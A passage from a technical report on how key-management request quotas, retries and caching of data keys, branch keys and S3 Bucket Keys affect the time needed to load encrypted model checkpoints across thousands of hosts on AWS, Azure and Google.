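| AWS, largest regions | 100,000 | 0.02 s | 1.25 s | 20 s | 125 s |
| AWS, London and similar | 20,000 | 0.1 s | 6.3 s | 100 s | 10.4 min |
| AWS, most other regions | 10,000 | 0.2 s | 12.5 s | 3.3 min | 21 min |
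| Azure Managed HSM, AES-256, one partition | 2,200 | 0.9 s | 57 s | 15 min | – |
| AWS CloudHSM key store | 1,800 | 1.1 s | 69 s | 18.5 min | 1.9 h |
| Google, software key | 1,000 | 2 s | 2.1 min | 33 min | – |
| Google, HSM key | 500 | 4 s | 4.2 min | 67 min | – |
| Azure Key Vault, RSA-2048 in HSM | 200 | 10 s | 10.4 min | 2.8 h | – |
| Google, external key | 100 | 20 s | 21 min | 5.6 h | – |

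The last column applies only to S3. The Google rows for software and HSM keys are planning figures, since Google may serve the requests faster. It may even serve a short burst immediately, because 2,000 unwraps use only 3% of a software key's one-minute allowance.

These times don't simply add to the loading time, because hosts can request some keys while they transfer other files. With perfect overlap, the load takes as long as the slower of the two:

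loading time ≥ max(transfer time, N/Q)

If the transfer took 3 minutes 13 seconds, as it did for ByteDance's 1,440 machines, the key requests would finish within that time in all four cases in AWS's largest regions. In London they would finish in time unless S3 decrypted the ranges. In a region with a quota of 10,000 requests per second, two million requests would take about seven seconds longer than the transfer.

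A CloudHSM key store can handle the 125,000 requests of case (b) in the time available, but two million requests would extend the checkpoint load by about 15 minutes. With 2,000 hosts waiting, each restart would waste about 510 host-hours. If the cluster restarted 4.6 times a day, as Meta's interruption rate implies, it would lose about 5% of its capacity to waiting for keys.

### Throttling and retries

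Once requests exceed the quota, AWS KMS rejects the excess for the rest of that second with a `ThrottlingException` instead of queuing it. Google and Azure return HTTP status 429 (Too Many Requests). Clients of all three services must retry rejected requests, and the timing of the retries determines how close the cluster gets to the minimum delay.

The usual method is exponential backoff, in which the client waits longer after each failure. Jitter adds a random element so that clients don't all return at the same moment. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula its client libraries use after a throttling error:

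delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 s, 1 s × 2ⁿ)

Here n is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. The first wait is between zero and one second, the second between zero and two, and no wait exceeds 20 seconds.

Jitter makes a large difference when thousands of hosts start together. Suppose each of the 2,000 hosts runs eight loading processes, and all 16,000 processes request their first key at once from a CloudHSM key store. At 1,800 requests per second, the store could serve them in about nine seconds. Without jitter, the rejected processes would all retry after 1 second, then after another 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and every 20 seconds after that. The store would serve 1,800 requests in each wave and receive none in between. The ninth and last wave would arrive at 91 seconds, so the last process would wait about a minute and a half for its key.

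With jitter, the retries fill the gaps between waves. The total time will still exceed nine seconds, because random timing sends more requests than the quota allows in some seconds and fewer in others.

A more serious problem is that AWS's libraries make only three attempts by default, with a combined wait of at most three seconds. The key store can serve at most about 7,200 requests in that time, so more than half of the 16,000 processes would get an error instead of a key. If the loading program treats the error as fatal, the job fails, and a scheduler that restarts it automatically will produce the same burst of requests again.

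Allowing ten attempts raises the average combined wait to about 55 seconds, which is enough for this burst. But the libraries also limit retries with tokens. Each client starts with 500 and uses five for every retry after throttling. Successful requests restore tokens, but a process that requests 1,000 keys at once can run out after about 100 retries if most of its requests are rejected. The client then returns errors without retrying. Requesting keys a few at a time avoids this.

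AWS made these rules the default on November 10, 2026, although availability varies between its libraries and older versions use different timings. An adaptive mode also slows a client's first attempts as well as its retries when it detects throttling. AWS recommends this mode for programs that call a single operation at high volume and can tolerate delay, which describes a checkpoint loader quite well.

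Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault throttling guidance* recommends waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, after which the errors should have stopped. This cluster would probably still get errors, because in those 31 seconds a vault with an HSM-protected RSA-2048 key can perform only 6,200 unwraps, about 5% of the 125,000 needed when each copy reads each file once. The guidance also contradicts itself on whether rejected requests use up the quota, excluding them in one passage and counting all requests in another.

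When several layers of software retry a request, their attempts multiply. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, describes a chain of five services that each try three times. If the database at the end starts failing, its load can rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Similarly, if a checkpoint loader makes three attempts and the AWS library it uses makes three attempts for each of those, they can send nine requests for one key. Amazon usually retries at only one layer.

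Better still, the operator can avoid the rejections by giving each host a fixed starting offset, which spreads the 16,000 first requests over about ten seconds. The last host to start waits about ten seconds, but in a synchronous job throttling would probably have delayed it at least that long. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends deriving such offsets from the host's identity instead of choosing new ones at random each time, because an overload then recurs in the same pattern and engineers can trace it more easily.

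### How long one unwrap takes

Latency is the time one request takes, and throughput is the number of requests a service completes per second. A service that handles many requests at once can have high throughput even if each request takes a noticeable time. A higher quota raises the permitted throughput but does not reduce the latency of a request that would have succeeded anyway.

In *benchmarks load tests* by Cosmian, which sells key management software, one client sending requests one after another completed about 8,100 encryptions per second, with a median latency of 0.1 milliseconds. Four concurrent clients reached 23,300 per second at the same median latency. With eight, the server was saturated and requests waited longer, so the median latency rose to 0.4 milliseconds while throughput fell to 18,500 per second.

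Public measurements of unwrap latency at the large cloud services are scarce. In *performance issue boto3 kms decrypt method*, a developer, idanf, reports that most AWS KMS `Decrypt` calls from a program on AWS Lambda took about 40 milliseconds, but an occasional call took 500, even with identical input. These timings come from a single program and probably date from several years ago. AWS requires external key stores to answer within 250 milliseconds, according to Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary*.

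Setting up a connection may explain part of the variation. The Amazon Builders' Library describes an internal system in which opening a new secure connection took over 20 milliseconds, enough to make some first requests time out. The engineers fixed this by opening connections before the program received traffic. A loader could do the same while it waits for its list of files.

If 40 milliseconds is typical, one unwrap is short compared with the transfer of an 800 MB file:

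| Transfer rate per host | Time for 800 MB | 40 ms as a share of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 0.64 s | 6% |
| 2.5 GB per second (Lablup's average during restarts) | 0.32 s | 13% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 0.064 s | 63% |

A host that reads 62 or 63 files and waits for each key in turn spends about 2.5 seconds waiting in total. If it reads all 1,000 files, it waits 40 seconds. Requesting the next key while the current file is still arriving avoids nearly all of this wait, except on the fastest networks.

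Occasional slow calls also matter little. If one call in a hundred took half a second and each copy read each file once, the worst-affected of the 2,000 hosts would probably have about five slow calls, delaying the whole job by 2.5 seconds.

Latency matters more when S3 unwraps a key for every 8 MB range. At 10 gigabits per second, a range takes 6.4 milliseconds to transfer, so a 40-millisecond unwrap before each one would take about six times as long as the transfer. S3's connection to KMS may well be faster than a Lambda function's, though. Loaders can compensate for the latency by requesting many ranges in parallel, but this increases the number of simultaneous calls to KMS.

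Latency can keep a cluster below its quota. If each of 2,000 hosts requests one key at a time and waits 40 milliseconds for the answer, the cluster can't exceed 50,000 requests per second. In AWS's largest regions, such a cluster would be throttled only if other programs in the account were using the rest of the quota.

### Google's internal key service

Google's internal key service, which its storage systems use to wrap and unwrap data keys, has far greater capacity than any of these default quotas. It is separate from Cloud KMS, the product Google sells. *High Availability in the Internal Google Key Management System (KMS)* (Kanagala, Möller and colleagues, 2018) reports about 10 million requests per second, with 99.9% served in under 200 microseconds. At that rate, the 12.5 million requests in the example cluster's worst case would take 1.25 seconds.

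The service ran as about 10,000 processes, each with the wrapping keys in ordinary memory. This works because a wrapping key never changes, and Google rotates keys by adding new versions. The servers therefore don't have to coordinate with one another or consult a database before answering, and Google can add capacity by starting more of them. Each processor core could process 4,000 to 12,000 requests per second, so 10,000 cores could handle several times the reported load.

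Keeping the wrapping keys in the memory of thousands of general-purpose servers, instead of inside HSMs, made the service faster but left the keys more exposed. Google protected them with further layers of keys, access checks and verification of the software that requested them.

In a 2019 talk reported in InfoQ's *Secrets at Planet-Scale*, Google engineer Anvita Pandit described tens of millions of requests per second and a 99.9th-percentile latency of 6 milliseconds, 30 times the 2018 figure. The later figure may include network time, but neither source explains the difference.

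The service also failed early on, in January 2014, when a program that merged different teams' key settings produced a truncated file. Google distributed the file to all its key servers, and Gmail and other products went down for up to two hours. Kanagala and colleagues concluded that the key service had become a single point of failure that other services needed even to start. Google responded by releasing changes gradually and isolating regions from one another, and reported no downtime in the next four years.

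One flipped bit in a wrapped key can make a large amount of data unreadable, so the servers unwrap every key they have just wrapped before they return it. With a checkpoint, the owner would lose an 800 MB file and might not notice until the next restart.

### When a higher quota is enough

A higher quota is the simplest remedy when the requests are necessary, the limit is adjustable and the shortfall is small. The example cluster fits this case if every host reads every file and the AWS region has a limit of 10,000 requests per second. Its two million requests average 10,400 per second over a load of 3 minutes 13 seconds, so an increase to 20,000 would cover them with some room for bursts. The loading software would need no changes, no host would keep a key for longer than before, and KMS would still check and log every unwrap.

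The operator has to arrange a quota increase before the load arrives. Google offers an automatic adjuster that sets limits according to a project's typical usage, and recommends one to two weeks of gradually rising traffic for new projects. It also lets customers request a specific limit in advance, which better suits a cluster that is quiet for hours and then makes 125,000 requests in a few minutes.

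A quota increase cannot help with a CloudHSM key store, but the customer could create several stores and divide the files among them. Unwrapping two million keys in 3 minutes 13 seconds would take six stores, each with its own HSMs. AWS allows ten stores per account and region by default, and ten would need at least about 11.6 minutes to handle 12.5 million requests. Azure Managed HSM has a similar constraint, because more throughput requires more hardware and a subscription can have only five instances per region.

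Raising a quota also does not reduce duplicate calls, and the customer still pays for them. AWS's *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments* describes this problem at NICE Actimize, which makes software for detecting financial crime. Its programs already cached data keys, but when a key expired, many threads called KMS separately at the same moment. After the company changed the cache so that one thread made the call and the others waited for the result, its KMS costs fell by 77%.

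A checkpoint loader can also request the same data key more often than necessary. If all 1,000 files share one data key but each of a host's eight processes requests it separately, the cluster makes 16,000 calls instead of the 2,000 it would make with one request per host. S3 wastes even more calls when it decrypts in 8 MB ranges. In a region with a default quota of 10,000, the operator would need more than six times that quota to keep S3's calls from delaying the load. Nearly all of those calls would return a key that S3 had just received.

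## Caching data keys on the client

A host that decrypts its own files can avoid repeat calls to the KMS by caching the data keys it has already unwrapped. The AWS Encryption SDK, Amazon's library for client-side encryption, includes a cache for this. The number of calls it saves on a checkpoint depends on how the writer assigned keys to files and how often the loader requests them, and in the simplest case it saves none. The cache also can't reduce the calls S3 makes when S3 decrypts the files, because the host never receives those keys.

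### How a lookup works

The cache itself is a store of keys in the memory of one program. A separate component, the caching manager, determines whether the program may use an entry. (AWS's full name for it is the caching cryptographic materials manager.) AWS's *Data key caching details* sets out the steps for writing a file. Reading follows the same steps with a different KMS call:

1. The program passes an encrypted file to the library and specifies a caching manager.
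2. The manager searches the store for an entry that matches the request.
3. If it finds one, it checks the entry against limits that the programmer has set.
4. If the entry is within its limits, the manager returns the data key and the library decrypts the file without calling the KMS.
5. If the entry has exceeded a limit, the manager evicts it and continues as if nothing had matched.
6. If nothing matches, the library sends the wrapped key to the KMS. The manager stores the plaintext key that comes back, then returns it.

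On a write, step 6 requests a new data key, and the manager stores both the plaintext and the wrapped copy.

A cache entry matches a request only if it has the same algorithm and encryption context. On a read, the wrapped key must match too. AWS notes in its account of the NICE Actimize system that each distinct wrapped key has its own entry.

| Entry from a write | Entry from a read |
| --- | --- |
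| Plaintext data key | Plaintext data key |
| One or more wrapped copies of it | – |
| Encryption context | – |
| Algorithm | – |
| Signing key, if the program signs its files | Signature verification key, if the file has a signature |
| Usage counters and other metadata | Usage counters and other metadata |

Write entries and read entries aren't interchangeable. AWS's Python library computes their identifiers with separate functions, so a host that has just written a file must still call the KMS to read it back.

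Two managers don't share entries by default, even if they use the same store, according to AWS's *CachingCryptoMaterialsManager*. A loader that creates a new manager for every file will never get a hit. Giving managers the same partition ID makes them share entries, but AWS recommends against this unless the application needs it, because it can bypass access controls. Suppose a service loads models for two teams and has a manager for each team's credentials. If both managers have the same partition ID, a load for one team can get the other team's key from the cache without the KMS checking whether the first team has permission to use it.

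The store has a fixed capacity and, when full, evicts the least recently used entry. In its launch post for the feature, AWS suggests starting with 5 to 10 entries. Ten entries are more than enough for a loader that finishes one file before it starts the next. But if a loader cycles through 62 files, reading one range from each in turn, the store will evict the first file's key before the loader returns to it, and every lookup will miss. Raising the capacity to 63 fixes this, and the keys themselves take up only about 2 KB of memory.

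AES-GCM's limit on encryptions per key applies to each file separately, even when files share a data key. As AWS explains, the SDK derives a fresh key for each file from the data key and a random 256-bit value. It caches data keys only for algorithms that include this step. The SDK encrypts each file in 4 KB frames, using the frame number as the IV. An 800 MB file needs about 195,000 frames, far below the limit of 2³² per derived key.

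### Limits on a cached key

AWS's *Setting cache security thresholds* describes three limits:

| Limit | Allowed values | Default | Applies to reading? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum age | Anything above 0 | None (the programmer must choose) | Yes |
| Maximum messages | 1 to 2³² | 2³² | No |
| Maximum bytes | 0 to 2⁶³ − 1 | 2⁶³ − 1 | No |

A message is whatever the program encrypts in one operation, which here means one file.

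The last column comes from the reference pages for the Java version. In AWS's *CachingCryptoMaterialsManager.Builder*, the maximum age applies to both encryption and decryption, but the other two limits are documented only as caps on what a key may encrypt. In *CryptoMaterialsCache*, a lookup for encryption adds to the entry's usage count, while a lookup for decryption has no such count. This makes sense because encrypting more files under a key increases what a thief could read with it, whereas decrypting the same file again does not.

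On a host that only loads checkpoints, therefore, only the maximum age matters of the three. The age is measured from when the manager adds the entry, no matter how often the program uses it. Expiry limits how long the key stays usable and makes the host pass the KMS's permission check again. It isn't needed for correctness, since a wrapped key always unwraps to the same data key.

An expired key can remain in memory. The manager won't use it, but the Java interface allows a store to keep expired entries until it evicts them for some other reason. When a loader finishes, it could call the C library's function for emptying the whole store. AWS's *Caching APIs* warns that entries other threads add during the call may survive.

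AWS sets no upper bound on the maximum age, so a mistake in units can go unnoticed. The JavaScript version measures age in milliseconds and the others in seconds. A programmer who copies a setting of 60,000 from JavaScript into Python changes the maximum age from one minute to 16.7 hours.

The message and byte limits control how many files share a key when a program writes a checkpoint. With a 10 GB limit, one data key can encrypt twelve 800 MB files. A thirteenth would bring the total to 10.4 GB, so the manager evicts the key and gets a new one. The limit doesn't apply to a key's first use, so the program can still encrypt a file larger than the limit, but no later file will reuse that key.

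The manager needs each file's size in advance to apply the byte limit, so it doesn't use the cache for streamed data of unknown size. To use the cache, a program that streams its checkpoint to storage therefore has to declare a maximum size for each file. In the C and Node.js versions, encryption fails if the data exceeds that maximum, according to the Spanish edition of AWS's how-to guide, *Cómo utilizar el almacenamiento en caché de claves de datos*.

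### Which versions still have the cache

AWS is moving away from this cache in its newer libraries:

| Version of the SDK | Data-key cache |
| --- | --- |
| C 2.4 | Yes |
| JavaScript | Yes |
| Java 2.x | Yes |
| Java 3.x | Deprecated, and works only with the older interface for root keys |
| Python 4.x | Still documented, but AWS keeps the example in a "legacy" folder |
| .NET | No |
| Rust and Go | AWS gives no examples |

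The Java 3.x entry combines two AWS sources. *Data key caching* (2026) describes the restriction to the older interface, and *Data key caching example code* calls the cache deprecated. According to a comment in the Spanish guide, Java 3.x doesn't support the cache at all. For Python, the version 4.0.2 documentation includes a page for the caching module, *aws_encryption_sdk.materials_managers.caching*. Python support matters for checkpoints because popular loading programs such as vLLM and Transformers are written in Python.

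AWS offers the hierarchical keyring for Java 3.x, Python 4.x, .NET 4.x, Rust and Go. This keyring caches a wrapping key instead of individual data keys.

### Reusing a key and remembering a key

AWS uses the term "data key caching" for both writing and reading. A program that caches keys while writing encrypts several files with one data key, which permanently changes how the checkpoint is encrypted, whereas caching while reading only saves the program from unwrapping the same key again and leaves the files unchanged.

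Saving a checkpoint hardly needs a cache, because even an 18-second save makes 56 requests per second, which is within every default quota except Azure Key Vault's lowest. Reusing keys helps later, when thousands of hosts read the files.

If the 16 hosts of one model copy write the checkpoint and each encrypts its 62 or 63 files with one cached data key, the save takes 16 requests instead of 1,000. If every copy later loads the checkpoint with the files divided the same way, each host unwraps one key and reuses the cached key for the rest of its files. The 2,000 hosts then make 2,000 requests instead of 125,000.

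This works only if the files were saved by a few programs, since each program has its own cache. If 1,000 hosts each wrote one file, the checkpoint would still have 1,000 data keys.

The wrapped copies of a data key must also be identical, or the reader's cache will treat them as unrelated and miss on all of them. The SDK puts the same wrapped key in every file that shares a data key. A program that instead sent the data key to AWS KMS for wrapping once per file would get a different result each time, because the service uses a fresh random number for every encryption.

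A less obvious drawback is that files can share a cached key only if they have the same encryption context, so the context can name the training run and step but not the file number. An attacker who can write to storage could then swap files 17 and 18 of a checkpoint, and both would decrypt without an error. The loader would need another way to detect the swap, such as a signed list of file hashes.

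### The hit rate

The hit rate is the share of key requests that the cache can answer without calling the KMS. For one host reading a checkpoint, it is

hit rate = 1 − distinct wrapped keys / key requests

The first request for each key misses. All later requests hit if the entry hasn't expired, the cache has enough capacity, and no two threads request a missing key at the same moment.

Under these assumptions, the example cluster gives:

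| How the files are encrypted and read | Key requests per host | Distinct keys per host | Hit rate | KMS requests, whole cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A key per file, each file read once per copy | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0% | 125,000 |
| A key per file, every host reads every file | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 2,000,000 |
| A key per file, each file read once per copy, with a key request for every 8 MB range | 6,250 | 62.5 | 99% | 125,000 |
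| A key per 100 files, each copy's hosts taking files in rotation | 62.5 | 10 | 84% | 20,000 |
| A key per writing host, files divided as when saved | 62.5 | 1 | 98.4% | 2,000 |

The cache saves nothing if each file has its own key and the loader unwraps that key only once, as a straightforward loader would. This is true even if every host reads the whole checkpoint, because each host makes many requests but never requests the same key twice.

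The 99% in the third row overstates the cache's benefit. The cache eliminates over 12 million calls only because the loader made 100 requests for each file. A loader that unwrapped the key once and kept it in a variable until it finished the file would make the same 125,000 KMS requests without a cache. An operator should therefore watch the number of calls in the KMS log as well as the hit rate.

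When a data key covers more than one file, the number of key requests depends on how the files are divided among hosts. In the fourth row, the checkpoint has ten data keys, each covering 100 consecutive files. If the hosts of a copy take files in turn, so that the first host reads files 1, 17, 33 and so on, each host needs all ten keys. If each host instead reads a consecutive block of 62 or 63 files, it needs only one or two keys, and the cluster makes 3,000 requests instead of 20,000.

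A host also cannot use keys cached on another host. The cluster needs only 1,000 distinct keys for its 125,000 file reads, so a single cache shared by every host would have a hit rate of 99.2%. But with 2,000 separate caches, each of the 125 hosts that read file 17 has to unwrap that file's key.

### What a restart changes

The SDK's cache is lost when its program exits. Restarting a training job normally starts new loading processes, so each host begins with an empty cache and the cluster repeats all its requests. AWS advises never storing plaintext data keys on disk, which rules out saving the cache there between runs.

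An operator could instead run a small separate program on each host that keeps the cache in memory while the training job restarts. If the host reads the same files from the same checkpoint before the keys expire, the second load needs no KMS calls.

However, this would not help with most training restarts. At Meta's interruption rate, the example cluster restarts about every five hours. If it saves every 33 minutes, it writes about nine new checkpoints between restarts, each with new data keys. The job resumes from the latest checkpoint, but the cache holds keys for the one it loaded five hours earlier. The hosts that wrote the latest checkpoint may have its keys in write entries, but the SDK doesn't use those for reading.

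Caching can avoid most key requests when a cluster repeatedly starts from the same checkpoint. If the example cluster started 26 times in 21 hours, like ByteDance's debugging-heavy job, and loaded the same files each time, a cache that survived restarts and had a maximum age of 24 hours would serve 25 of the 26 loads. Total requests would fall from 3.25 million to 125,000, a hit rate of 96%. But usable keys would stay in memory all day instead of for a few minutes.

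Inference fleets can benefit too, since they load the same released model repeatedly. The number of requests saved depends on whether each host loads the same files as before. If the scheduler assigned the 16 positions in each copy at random, a host would return to its old position only one time in 16, and the cluster would still make about 117,000 requests. If one failed machine were replaced and every other host kept its position, the new host would make 62 or 63 requests and the others none.

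### When many threads miss together

The hit-rate formula assumes that the first request for a key finishes before the next one starts. In a cache stampede, many threads look for the same missing key at once, and each thread calls the KMS.

Parallel loaders can send duplicate KMS requests for the same data key. Suppose a host reads each file with eight threads, each of which fetches a different 8 MB range and requests the data key. All eight find the cache empty. The first KMS reply might take 40 milliseconds, and the other seven threads send their own requests before it arrives. This can happen at the start of every file, so a host could make 500 calls instead of 62 or 63. The hit rate would fall only from 99% to 92%, but the cluster would make a million KMS requests instead of 125,000.

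A stampede has longer-lasting effects on a write. Each thread that misses the cache gets a different new data key, so the files end up with more distinct keys than the programmer intended, and every later reader has to unwrap the extra ones. AWS reports that at NICE Actimize, the number of unique data keys reached 30% of the number of records in the database. By the hit-rate formula, a program that read every record once would have a hit rate of at most 70%, even with an unlimited cache.

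One remedy is to allow only one request in flight for each key. NICE Actimize did this by adding a second cache, built with the Java library Caffeine, between the SDK and AWS KMS. The same limit would bring the eight-thread loader back to one call per file.

Another remedy is to refresh a key before it expires. The default cache in AWS's hierarchical keyring has one thread fetch a replacement 10 seconds before expiry, while the other threads keep using the old entry. NICE Actimize's cache refreshes its entries after an hour by default, and threads can likewise keep using the old value while one of them fetches the new one. The old key remains usable until the reply arrives, so a refresh interval like this does not strictly limit the key's age.

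Both remedies coordinate threads within one program, so they don't help when keys expire on 2,000 hosts at the same time. If the whole checkpoint shared one data key with a maximum age of 60 seconds, and loading took 3 minutes 13 seconds, each host would fetch the key four times. Because the hosts start together, all 2,000 would send their requests at once, about once a minute. Choosing each host's maximum age at random between 48 and 60 seconds would spread the first renewal over 12 seconds, at about 170 requests per second. AWS's description doesn't include this technique, but it works for the same reason as jitter in retries.

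Setting a maximum age longer than the checkpoint takes to load is simpler. With a maximum age of five minutes, no key would expire during the load, and each host would make one request.

The 77% fall in NICE Actimize's KMS costs is a poor guide to what a checkpoint loader would save. The company processes millions of small messages for hundreds of customers, and its threads repeatedly request the same keys. A loader that already unwraps each file's key only once has no duplicate calls to remove. AWS also gives no separate figures for call counts, hit rate or latency.

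### How little caching is enough

The general advice from AWS is to use as little caching as cost and performance allow, and none if a higher request quota solves the problem. The launch post gives four examples of how to choose the limits:

| Situation | Suggested limit |
| --- | --- |
| The key service handles 100 requests per second, but the application encrypts 1,000 messages per second | 10 messages per key |
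| 1,000 messages per second, $0.01 per key request, and a budget of $100,000 a month | 275 messages per key |
| Bursts of 100 messages per second for five seconds each minute, at $0.01 per key request | 3 messages per key and a maximum age of 20 seconds |
| Key requests cost up to $1.00 each, and policy allows 10 GB of data per key | 10 GB per key |

In the second example, the application encrypts about 2.6 billion messages in a 30-day month. Its budget pays for 10 million key requests, or one for every 260 messages, so a limit of 275 messages per key leaves a small margin. In the third example, each burst of 500 messages needs 167 keys instead of 500. The maximum age of 20 seconds prevents the next burst, 55 seconds later, from reusing those keys.

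All four examples concern writing, but the method in the first also works for a checkpoint that many hosts will read. The operator divides the request rate the load would need by the rate the key service allows, then rounds up to get the number of files per key.

When every host in the example cluster reads every file in 3 minutes 13 seconds, the load requires 10,400 unwraps per second. This is 5.8 times the 1,800 per second that a CloudHSM key store allows, so six files should share each data key. The checkpoint then has 167 keys and the cluster makes 334,000 requests, which take at least 186 seconds, just under the 193-second transfer time. If each file is read once per copy under a Google HSM key, the load requires 650 unwraps per second and the limit is 500, so two files per key are enough.

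These ratios use average rates, so a burst at the start could still cause some throttling. They also assume that a host reads the files that share a key one after another. The cache then needs room for only one key at a time, and in the CloudHSM example it has to hold each key for only about 1.2 seconds. With one key for the whole checkpoint, the host would need to keep it for the entire load.

The operator has to choose the number of files per key when saving the checkpoint and can't change it later without re-encrypting the files. If the cluster grew to 4,000 hosts, the same CloudHSM key store would need 12 files per key.

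## Caching a wrapping key that opens many files

A data-key cache saves nothing the first time a host reads a file that has its own key. Caching an intermediate key does help, because that key also opens files the host has never read. An intermediate key is a wrapping key between the root key and the data keys. The root key wraps the intermediate key, which in turn wraps the data keys:

W₀ = Wrap(root key, IK)
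Wᵢ = Wrap(IK, DEKᵢ)

Here IK is the intermediate key and DEKᵢ is the data key of file i. When a host starts to load a checkpoint, it sends W₀ to the KMS and keeps the key that comes back. It then unwraps each file's data key itself:

IK = Unwrap(root key, W₀), in the KMS, once per host
DEKᵢ = Unwrap(IK, Wᵢ), on the host, once per file

Only the first of these steps needs a KMS request, so the number of files no longer affects the total. For the example cluster, with one intermediate key for the whole checkpoint, the counts are:

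| How the cluster reads the checkpoint | Requests without an intermediate key | Requests with one | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each file read once per copy | 125,000 | 2,000 | 98.4% |
| The same, but a changed layout makes each host open four times as many files | 500,000 | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| Every host reads every file | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 99.9% |

Encrypting the whole checkpoint with a single data key would also take only 2,000 requests. But with an intermediate key, each file still has its own data key. The file's encryption context can then include the file number, which lets the host detect swapped files. The master key in CryptoTensors serves the same purpose for the tensors in one file.

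Kubernetes, a system for running programs on clusters, made a similar change to reduce key requests for the passwords and other secrets it stores. Each secret used to have its own data key. *KEP-3299* (2022) describes how a restarted server began with an empty cache and fetched the keys one after another, which could exceed the key service's rate limit and delay the whole cluster. The new design keeps a 32-byte seed in memory and derives a new data key from it for every write, so the server calls the key service once per seed instead of once per secret.

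Kubernetes (2023) reports that, in a test with 12,000 secrets, the 95th-percentile time to encrypt one fell from 160 milliseconds to 80 microseconds. The comparison is inexact because the old and new designs ran on different clusters and the version tested still reused one data key instead of deriving new ones. But avoiding the network call must account for most of the 2,000-fold difference.

### Branch keys in the AWS hierarchical keyring

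AWS calls its intermediate keys branch keys. An administrator creates each one in advance, and the AWS Encryption SDK's hierarchical keyring reads it in wrapped form from a table in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. AWS's *Create an active branch key* explains that the library requests a new 32-byte key from the KMS in wrapped form only, so creating a branch key doesn't expose it.

To encrypt a file, the keyring works as follows.

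1. It generates a random data key on the host.
2. It looks for the branch key in its local cache. If the key is missing or has expired, the keyring fetches the wrapped copy from DynamoDB and has the KMS unwrap it.
3. It derives a new wrapping key from the branch key and a random 16-byte salt.
4. It encrypts the data key with this wrapping key. The file then carries the wrapped data key, the salt and the version of the branch key.

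AWS specifies the last two steps in enough detail to write them as formulas:

K = KDF(branch key, salt, "aws-kms-hierarchy")
(W, T) = AES-GCM(K, IV, AAD, DEK)

KDF is a key derivation function, here the keyed hash HMAC-SHA-256 in counter mode with a 32-byte output. The additional authenticated data consists of a fixed label, the branch key's identifier and version, and the file's encryption context. To read the file, a host takes the salt and branch key version from it, gets the matching branch key from its cache or through the KMS, derives K again and decrypts the data key.

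The derivation step lets one branch key protect more files. Without it, the branch key would wrap data keys directly under random IVs, and AES-GCM's limit of 2³² encryptions would apply. AWS's *Rotate your active branch key* gives the limit with derivation as 2⁹⁶, based on 28 bytes of randomness, which matches the combined length of the salt and the 12-byte IV. Both limits keep the chance of a repeated combination of key and IV below one in four billion. Checkpoints don't need the higher limit, since a job that saves 1,000 files every 33 minutes would take about 270 years to reach 2³².

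The operator must set a time limit for cached branch keys, and the cache holds up to 1,000 of them by default. In an AWS example with a 15-minute limit, 10,000 encryptions need one KMS call instead of 10,000. AWS's code samples use a 10-minute limit, which would cover a load that takes 3 minutes 13 seconds.

A checkpoint loader may save less than this example suggests. Each new keyring starts with an empty cache unless the programmer sets up a shared one, so a loader should create one keyring and use it for every file. A host that has just saved a checkpoint also has to call the KMS again to read it back, as with the data-key cache, though here only once.

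Python is a bigger problem, because AWS doesn't support the keyring in multithreaded Python programs. To read in parallel, a loader would have to run several processes, each with its own cache. With eight processes per host, the example cluster would make 16,000 requests instead of 2,000, which is still far below 125,000.

The keyring also makes loading depend on a second service, since every cache miss reads the DynamoDB table. AWS warns in *Create a key store* that if someone deletes the table, the files become unreadable even though the root key survives. According to AWS, only the hierarchical keyring can decrypt what it has encrypted. The C and JavaScript versions of the SDK don't have this keyring, so they can't decrypt the files.

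### Bucket-level keys inside S3

With S3 Bucket Keys, the storage service holds the intermediate key and the hosts never receive it. AWS KMS generates this key for a bucket (a named container for files in S3). S3 keeps the key for a limited time and uses it to create data keys for new files. When a host requests one of those files, S3 can recover the data key without calling KMS if it still has the bucket-level key used for that file.

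AWS says a bucket-level key can reduce the cost of KMS requests by up to 99%. S3 fetches such a key at least once per requester, and two callers count as different requesters if they use different accounts or roles, or the same role with different restrictions. The savings are therefore largest when a few requesters read many files in a short time and the same key protects all those files.

Temporary credentials used to greatly reduce the savings. When a program assumes a role, AWS gives it a session with short-lived credentials, and S3 used to fetch a separate key for each session. A cluster of 2,000 hosts with a session each would have counted as 2,000 requesters. According to AWS's *Enhance savings for read-heavy workloads with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, sessions with the same role and the same restrictions now share a key. In the customer workloads the S3 team analyzed, this raised the reduction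 in KMS requests from 55% to as much as 99%. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, had used Bucket Keys since 2020, and its KMS costs still fell by as much as half after the change.

For the example cluster, the difference between 55% and 99% is large. When S3 decrypts in 8 MB ranges, the load causes 12.5 million KMS calls without a bucket-level key:

| Reduction | Calls left | Minimum time at 10,000 per second | Minimum time with a CloudHSM key store |
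| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.5 million | 21 min | 1.9 h |
| 55% | 5.6 million | 9.4 min | 52 min |
| 99% | 125,000 | 12.5 s | 69 s |

The last column applies because Bucket Keys also work with root keys in custom key stores.

A checkpoint might do better than 99%. The writers create all 1,000 files within seconds or minutes, so a small number of bucket-level keys probably covers them, and the loading hosts can all use one role. If S3 fetched each key only once per requester, a load would take a few KMS calls. But AWS says only that S3 fetches each key "at least once" per requester and that the keys are short-lived, so an operator should count the calls in CloudTrail during a test load.

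Turning the feature on does not change files already in the bucket. The owner has to copy an old checkpoint over itself to bring it under a bucket-level key. The encryption context changes from the name of the file to the name of the bucket, so any access policy that refers to individual files stops working. Requests that reuse the bucket-level key skip the KMS's permission check.

In directory buckets, the feature is always on for ordinary reads and writes, but it does not apply to copies. AWS's *Using server-side encryption with Amazon KMS keys (SSE-KMS) in directory buckets* states that every copy request for a KMS-encrypted file causes its own KMS call. A team that copies the example checkpoint into a directory bucket before a load would make at least 1,000 calls, but only once, no matter how many hosts then read the checkpoint.

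### Google's layers of wrapping keys

Google's own storage systems use a longer chain of keys. Google Cloud describes it in a document last updated in May 2024, and Kanagala and colleagues gave rough machine counts for each layer in their 2018 talk:

| Layer | What it holds | Machines in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage systems | Encrypted data and wrapped data keys | Millions |
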